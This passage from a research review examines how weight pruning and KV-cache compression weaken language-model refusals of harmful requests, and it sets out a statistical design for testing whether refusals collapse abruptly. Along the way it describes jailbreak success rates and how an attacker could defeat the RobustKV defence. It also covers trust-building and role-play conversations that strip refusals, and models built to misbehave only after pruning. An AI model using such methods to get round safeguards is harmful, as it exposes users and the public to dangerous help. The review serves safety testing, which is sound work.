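At its best, the method lowered the attack success rate to 13%, compared with an average of 30% with the full cache, though the 13% comes from a single seed. The average score on 16 long-text tasks fell slightly, from 49.2 with the full cache to 47.6 with ordinary FastKV and 46.6 with the penalty at 10. Too strong a penalty undid the safety benefit, and Ni and Lao think this is because it removes so much of the prompt that the model can no longer identify the topic.

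The penalty's success is hard to reconcile with Ni and Lao's account of why ordinary FastKV fails. If the model complies because it has lost the harmful words, dropping more tokens linked to harm should make it comply more often. A list of the words each version removed would help resolve this. The method also needs testing on harmless requests that sound dangerous, since Ni and Lao measured only refusals of harmful ones. They built the harm direction from the same collection of requests that supplied their test prompts, so it may work less well on other requests.

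An earlier defence, RobustKV, works only by deleting tokens. According to Ni and Lao, it is based on the same observation, that a jailbreak's persuasive text has to attract more attention than the harmful request. It therefore drops roughly the fifth of tokens that receive the least attention, which tends to remove the request and leave the model with nothing harmful to answer. Ni and Lao call the defence effective, but point out that an attacker could write prompts that draw more attention to the request, and that some role-play jailbreaks may already do so.

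Shortening an agent's history might also help it follow a rule, as long as the rule is kept. In Wang and colleagues' tool-use test, gpt-oss complied 65% of the time when the rule was at the start of the full history, and 96% when it had a summary with the list of rules attached. This comparison changes both the length of the history and the position of the rule, since the list comes immediately before the question. Attaching the same list to the full history would show whether removing the old text helps.

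Clearing old tool output is a more selective form of context pruning. In the version Salle and colleagues tested, the agent keeps roughly the last 40,000 tokens of tool results and replaces older ones with a short placeholder. The user's messages stay in place until the next full summary. Scores on the research papers stayed close to those with ordinary summaries. Clearing old output could also remove malicious instructions hidden in an old email or web page, though the model may already have acted on them by then. The experiment included no such instructions, so it doesn't show how much protection the method gives.

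## How to test for a threshold

An experiment to measure how abruptly refusals fail under pruning would need an open chat model, a standard pruning method, about 2,000 prompts and around 140 pruned copies of the model. The hard part is ruling out anything that could make a gradual decline look sudden or a sudden one look gradual. The same design works for context pruning, with the length of a summary or the share of cached tokens kept in place of the share of weights kept.

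### Predictions before data

Someone who expects a threshold can see one in almost any falling curve, so the first step is to write down what would count as a smooth decline and what would count as an abrupt one. For example, a researcher might call the decline smooth if sparsity has to rise by at least 4 percentage points for the refusal rate to fall from 90% to 10%, and abrupt if it has to rise by less than 1 point. Anything in between would be inconclusive. The researcher should also write down the model, the pruning method, the main measure and the results that would refute each hypothesis.

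Lu (2026), in *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression*, used this approach to test five ideas for compressing language models. Lu put the predictions in a public, time-stamped repository before an autonomous research agent collected the pilot data. To pass, an effect had to exceed the noise by three standard deviations across at least three random seeds. In each plan, Lu also listed the results that would lead to dropping the idea.

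Lu tested whether attention in GPT-2 Medium fades exponentially with the distance between tokens, which would allow distant tokens to be ignored with little loss. Lu predicted that an exponential curve would fit best in 65–85% of the attention heads, and that ignoring distant tokens would raise perplexity by 0.5–2%. The curve fit best in 2 of 384 heads, and perplexity rose by 96%. Lu had planned to drop the idea if the increase reached 5%, and did so. Without the predictions and the 5% limit, Lu could easily have presented the result as a success, because a crude alternative with the same budget raised perplexity to nearly 13,000, compared with 46 for the tested method.

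Lu's full record lists 18 completed studies, 17 of them negative. It also shows that fixing predictions in advance doesn't protect against bugs. One check passed with a correlation of 0.52, when the plan required at least 0.40. Lu later found that, on average, 84% of the text positions used to compute one of the two measures were padding, filler tokens added to make all texts equally long. Without the padding, the correlation was 0.05.

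Researchers could also predict, before pruning, the sparsity at which refusals will fail. *Scalpel and Brush* (2026) describes earlier work by the same group that uses a quantity from statistical physics to estimate the critical share of pruning from the unpruned network's activity. That work concerns accuracy, not refusals. A collapse at a sparsity predicted beforehand would be much harder to dismiss as a chance dip than one found by looking through the results.

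### Choosing the densities

The sweep should start with widely spaced densities, then add closely spaced ones where behaviour changes most. To see why, suppose the refusal rate at a sparsity of $s$ percent is

$$\text{refusal} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(s - 25)/w}}$$

The refusal rate falls to 50% at 25% sparsity, and $w$ sets the width of the drop. It falls from 90% to 10% over about $4.4w$ percentage points of sparsity, which is 4.4 points if $w$ is 1 and less than half a point if $w$ is 0.1.

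| Sparsity | Refusal rate if $w$ = 1 | Refusal rate if $w$ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 99% | 100% |
| 22% | 95% | 100% |
| 24% | 73% | 100% |
| 25% | 50% | 50% |
| 26% | 27% | 0% |
| 30% | 1% | 0% |

The choice of sparsity levels can matter more than the number of prompts. A study that tested only 20% and 30% sparsity would show the same collapse in both cases. At 24%, twenty prompts would usually be enough to tell them apart, because a model with a 73% refusal rate has only a 0.2% chance of refusing all twenty.

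The width also determines how much warning a researcher gets before refusals collapse. With $w$ = 1, the model answers 0.7% of harmful requests at 20% sparsity, 1.8% at 21% and 4.7% at 22%, and a researcher could extrapolate from these rates to a collapse near 25%. With $w$ = 0.1, the model refuses almost every harmful request until sparsity is within half a percentage point of the midpoint, so its behaviour at lower sparsity can't be used to predict the collapse.

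Finer steps can only narrow down the width, $w$. With steps of 1 percentage point, widths of 0.1 and 0.01 both give refusal rates of 100%, 50% and 0%, so a test at that spacing gives only an upper limit. If the midpoint is known to be 25% and the model refuses all 2,000 requests at 24%, $w$ is probably below about 0.15.

Published results can show only roughly where a model collapses. Liu and colleagues compare an image model that still works at 64.01% sparsity with one that has collapsed at 70.93%. From that pair alone, the collapse could be anywhere in a range of about 7 points. Pruning across that range removes 19% of the weights left at 64.01% sparsity.

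Taking small steps in sparsity only around the steepest drop reduces the number of models to test. Going from 0 to 70% sparsity in steps of 5 points takes 15 models, including the dense one. Steps of 1 point across the 10 points around the largest drop add eight models, and steps of a quarter point across the steepest 2 points add six. The total is 29 models, compared with 281 for quarter-point steps over the whole range. The closely spaced tests should use new prompts, because the largest drop in a first sweep is probably partly due to chance.

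Some pruning methods don't allow small steps. In a model with 32 blocks, removing one block raises sparsity by about 3 percentage points. In that case, the researcher can remove different blocks at the same sparsity to test whether a collapse depends on how many blocks are missing or on which ones.

### Repeats and controls

The next step is to repeat the sweep with different calibration sets. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of compressed financial models, repeated SparseGPT and Wanda with three independently drawn samples of Wikipedia text. Any training after pruning should also be repeated with several random seeds, the numbers that fix its random choices. Five calibration sets with 28 pruned models each would produce the 140 copies.

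The results should show every run, because an average can hide sudden changes. Suppose refusals collapse within half a point of sparsity in each run, but the midpoint of the drop varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of 1.7 points. The average over many runs then falls from 90% to 10% over about 4.4 points, like a single smooth decline with $w$ = 1, but a company that ships one pruned model gets one of the abrupt curves.

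In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in models of increasing size. They trained small models on addition with hundreds of seeds and tested them on longer numbers than they had seen. At many sizes, the models split into a group that could do the task and a group that couldn't. As size increased, the most common score jumped, but the average rose gradually because more and more runs succeeded. Performance across sizes looked smooth with some seeds and abrupt with others.

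Removing randomly chosen weights as a control shows whether a loss comes from which weights were pruned or from how many. The random weights should match the pruned ones in number and size within each grid, as they did in Orgad and colleagues' control. At high sparsity, random removal is a weak comparison because it ruins the model at a much lower sparsity than Wanda does. Lu's crude alternative was misleading for the same reason. Adding a model pruned to the same perplexity by another standard method therefore helps.

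A drop can also reflect a change in what pruning removes. In *Scalpel and Brush*, a language-model agent chose which neurons to remove from a small model, and correctness dropped with its largest selection, 22%. According to the paper, this doesn't prove a general threshold, because selections of different sizes also contained different neurons, distributed differently across the layers. Liu and colleagues found that the additional structural changes between their working and collapsed models were concentrated in two types of component.

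A researcher can reduce this problem by scoring all weights once on the dense model and removing them in that order, so that each step only adds to the one before. If refusals collapse at some step, the researcher can restore the last batch and instead remove the same number of other weights of the same size. If refusals collapse again, the amount removed is probably the cause. If they survive, the first batch contained something that refusals depend on.

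### Flips and sample size

Every model should answer the same prompts, because this makes small differences easier to detect. The researcher should count flips in both directions.

Suppose a dense model gives useful answers to 5% of harmful prompts and a pruned model to 7%. If each model had its own independent sample of prompts, the number of prompts per model would need to be

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.05 \times 0.95 + 0.07 \times 0.93)}{0.02^2} \approx 2{,}200$$

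Here 1.96 is the critical value for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real.

With shared prompts, the required number depends on how often the models disagree. If $f$ is the share of prompts on which they disagree and $d$ is the difference in their rates, the number of prompts is approximately

$$N = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{f} + 0.84\sqrt{f - d^2}\right)^2}{d^2}$$

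The table gives the result for different mixtures of flips, all of which raise the rate from 5% to 7%.

| Prompts that become harmful | Prompts that stop being harmful | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0% | 390 |
| 3% | 1% | 780 |
| 4% | 2% | 1,170 |
| 6% | 4% | 1,960 |

If the two models' answers were unrelated, they would disagree on about 11% of prompts, and pairing would not reduce the number of prompts needed. Nobody knows beforehand how many prompts the models will disagree on, so 2,000 prompts is a reasonable target.

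In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) based a test for compressed models on this idea. The test uses only the flips, because prompts on which both models agree give no evidence about which one is better. If compression has no overall effect, a flip is equally likely to go either way.

Suppose the dense model gives 100 harmful answers to 2,000 prompts and the pruned model gives 116. An ordinary comparison of the two rates gives a p-value of about 0.26, so the increase could easily be chance. If 28 answers became harmful and 12 stopped being harmful, the exact paired test gives a p-value of 0.017. Kübler and colleagues test only whether a model got worse. For refusals, a two-sided test is more suitable, since light pruning may also make a model safer.

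Small test sets can't establish small changes, even when both models are tested on the same prompts. If every prompt whose result changes does so in the same direction, five changes give a p-value of 0.06 and six give 0.03. A test of 100 prompts therefore can't establish a change of less than 6 percentage points at the 0.05 level. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) proposes publishing the smallest difference a benchmark can detect, along with the ratio of available to required prompts. AdvBench has 520 prompts, so if a comparison requires 780, the ratio is 0.67.

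The researcher should also run the dense model twice, because some flips occur without any pruning. Kübler and colleagues point out that the same model can give different answers on different hardware, with different software or in a different batch of requests, even when it always picks the most likely token. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes this kind of test, along with changes known to have an effect, to check whether the method can detect one. It also sets in advance how small a difference must be to count as no difference, since a non-significant result alone doesn't show that refusals are intact.

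Prompts that share a jailbreak template aren't independent. Hasan and colleagues' 2,250 prompts use only ten templates. If the changes from pruning have a correlation of 0.05 within a template, those prompts carry about as much information on how pruning affects new templates as 184 independent prompts. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends standard errors that allow for such clusters. But *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that such methods give unreliable intervals for small test sets, and that only a Bayesian model of the clusters worked at every size tested.

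If the model picks its words with some randomness, each prompt needs several answers, because averaging them reduces the noise that randomness adds. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that, on a set of 500 mathematics problems, the noise from the models' answers was typically more than twice as large as the noise from the choice of questions.

### Sorting and judging the answers

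Researchers should sort every answer to a harmful request as a refusal, a failed attempt or useful help, because the refusal rate alone can't show how dangerous a collapse in refusals is. Suppose refusals collapse at 45% sparsity and the ability to write useful answers collapses at 55%. Models between those points are the dangerous ones, because they rarely refuse and can still give useful help. If the ability collapses first, the sudden loss of refusals does much less harm.

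Every test should also include harmless prompts, ideally ones that closely resemble the harmful prompts. If the model stops refusing harmless and harmful prompts at the same sparsity, it has probably lost its general tendency to refuse.

Quicker measures can't replace these tests. *Damage Predicts Recovery* found that perplexity did not reliably show which financial tasks a compressed model had lost. Similarity between the compressed and dense models' internal values can also be misleading. Llama-3's accuracy collapsed when Shi and colleagues removed half of its blocks. The average internal values at its last block still closely resembled those at block 24 of the dense model, but the values at the position where the model picks an answer resembled only those at block 9.

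The judge that labels the answers needs to be checked on the pruned models' output. Suppose a judge catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 3% of harmless ones. If 5% of the dense model's answers are harmful, the judge will report 7.4%. If pruning makes the text odder and the judge then wrongly flags 5% of harmless answers, it will report 9.3%, even though the true rate is still 5%. That false increase is about as large as the difference the 2,200 prompts were meant to detect.

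People should label a random sample of answers at several densities, especially on both sides of a suspected drop, without knowing which model wrote each answer. Xu and colleagues checked their automated judge against human labels and against a second judge, Llama Guard 3, which agreed with it on 93% of answers. But two automated judges can share a weakness, such as treating garbled text as a refusal, so agreement between them can't replace human labels.

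### Pass-or-fail scores and margins

A pass-or-fail score can make a smooth change look sudden. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) proposed that many "emergent abilities" seem to appear abruptly as models get larger because of how researchers score the answers.

Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer that counts as correct only if every digit is right. If mistakes are independent and a model gets 50%, 80% and then 95% of digits right as it grows, it gets 3%, 33% and 77% of the sums right. Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3 models' arithmetic by the number of changes needed to correct each answer, and the apparent jump in ability became a smooth improvement. They also found that with more test questions, small models that had seemed unable to do the sums scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more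 than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring methods, both pass-or-fail.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" describes an experiment that created a jump on purpose. The researchers trained image-compressing networks of increasing size, and the errors shrank smoothly as the networks grew. But when the researchers counted only the images with an error below a chosen cut-off, the larger networks suddenly seemed to acquire a new ability.

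*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) writes the general form of such a score as

$$A_s = P(Z_s > \tau)$$

where $Z_s$ is an underlying score for a model of size $s$ and $\tau$ is the pass mark. Refusals fit this form if $s$ stands for sparsity, $Z_s$ for the refusal margin and $\tau$ for zero, so the argument applies to them too.

Jason Wei replies to this argument in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He agrees that softer scores often change smoothly but points out that the strict score may be the one that matters. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 needs 38, so 37 is of little use. He also notes that when models write words in phonetic symbols, the curve of prediction loss itself bends sharply at a certain model size. He thinks finer measurements might show a continuous curve, but the practical problem would remain because nobody could have predicted the rise from the flat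 part.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models and compared their test scores with their loss on the training text. On MMLU and three other tests, models did no better than chance until their loss fell below about 2.2. For MMLU and a similar Chinese exam, they also measured the probability of the correct answer, a continuous score, and found the same threshold. However, the Brier score, which is also continuous, was already improving before that point. Accuracy climbed gradually after the threshold, so the results support a point where improvement begins more than a sudden jump.

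Zhao and colleagues found that their two groups of runs stayed separate under a continuous score, so the split was not just an effect of pass-or-fail scoring. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule out real emergent abilities. We therefore can't use their argument to determine how refusals fail under pruning, but it shows why a refusal curve alone is not enough to test for a threshold.

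Researchers should report both the refusal rate and the margins. To estimate a margin, they can compare how likely the model is to begin its answer with a typical refusal phrase and with a typical compliant one. If the refusal rate drops suddenly while the margins decline steadily, measurements at lower sparsity could have predicted the drop. If the margins also drop suddenly, pruning has probably broken something that refusals depend on. Pruning can also change how a model words its refusals, so researchers need to check at each sparsity level that the phrases they use are still typical.

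Measuring margins can't replace checking the model's answers. Wen and colleagues found that pruned models often identify a right answer they no longer write, and a model may likewise favour complying with a request without being able to carry it out. What a model does also matters more to its users than how close the decision was. If an agent deletes a company's backups, the company loses them even if the margin only moved from slightly above zero to slightly below. A sudden rise in harmful actions is a safety problem even when the underlying change is smooth.

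### Fitting a break

The researcher can decide between the two hypotheses by fitting a smooth curve and a broken one to the refusal rates, then checking which more accurately predicts runs left out of the fit. The smooth curve could be the logistic formula with its midpoint and width left free, and the broken curve could be two gently sloping lines with a jump between them.

The broken curve has an advantage because the researcher picks the position of the break after seeing the data. If the researcher tested 20 independent positions, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 64%. Neighbouring positions share most of their data, so the real chance is lower, but still far above 5%.

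Simulation can correct for this. The researcher generates many artificial data sets from the fitted smooth curve, with realistic differences between calibration sets, and searches each one for its best break. The break found in the real data is convincing only if it improves the fit more than nearly all of the artificial ones do. Finding it again at the same position with new calibration sets and prompts would be stronger evidence.

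Lu was similarly cautious about a curve found this way. As models grew from 14 million to 12 billion weights, the share of attention heads with exponential decay fell and then rose, and a U-shaped curve fit it better than the steady trend in the plan. Lu recorded the U-shape only as a hypothesis for later work.

A single score for sharpness can also miss a sharp jump. One score used in the emergence debate divides the total change by the square root of the median squared step. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* gives the example of four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The total change is 85 points and the square root of the median squared step is 10, so the result is 8.5. That was below the cut-off for emergence, even though the last step is 70 points, because the median doesn't depend on the size of the largest step.

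The correction for searching for a threshold should cover every model, measure and set of prompts in the study. Schaeffer and colleagues note that BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 scores and about ten families of models, so some jumps would appear by chance. The software described in *evalci* (2026) adjusts for all the comparisons a researcher ran, including the ones that would otherwise go unreported.

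### Other sizes and the shipped version

The whole test should then cover several model sizes from one family, to check whether the drop gets narrower as models grow, as it would in a true phase transition. Even a consistent trend may hold for only one family. Lu found an effect of model size that persisted in one family when the test text changed, but reversed in another family at the same sizes.

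The final tests must use the version people will run, which may combine pruning with quantization, further training, a system prompt and software that shortens the context. Ferrara found that file labels don't reliably describe what the files contain. Xu and colleagues found that vLLM's 8-bit cache removed far more refusals than their own 8-bit simulation did.

Another test used speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a model, in which a smaller model drafts tokens for a larger one to check. When the checking model, Qwen 7B, used a 4-bit cache, the refusal rate fell from 63.2% to zero. The speed and the share of accepted drafts stayed within a plausible range, so a company that monitored only those would not have noticed the drop in refusals.

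The tests should include longer conversations as well as single requests. With a 4-bit cache, Qwen lost 75% of its refusals in conversations where a user built up trust, changed the context or set up a role-play. Mistral lost none in those conversations, although it had lost some on single requests. Qwen did worse on both kinds of prompt here, but the order in which two models fail can depend on the kind of prompt.

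Testing only the dense model would also miss deliberate sabotage. *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) showed that someone can build a model that misbehaves only after pruning.
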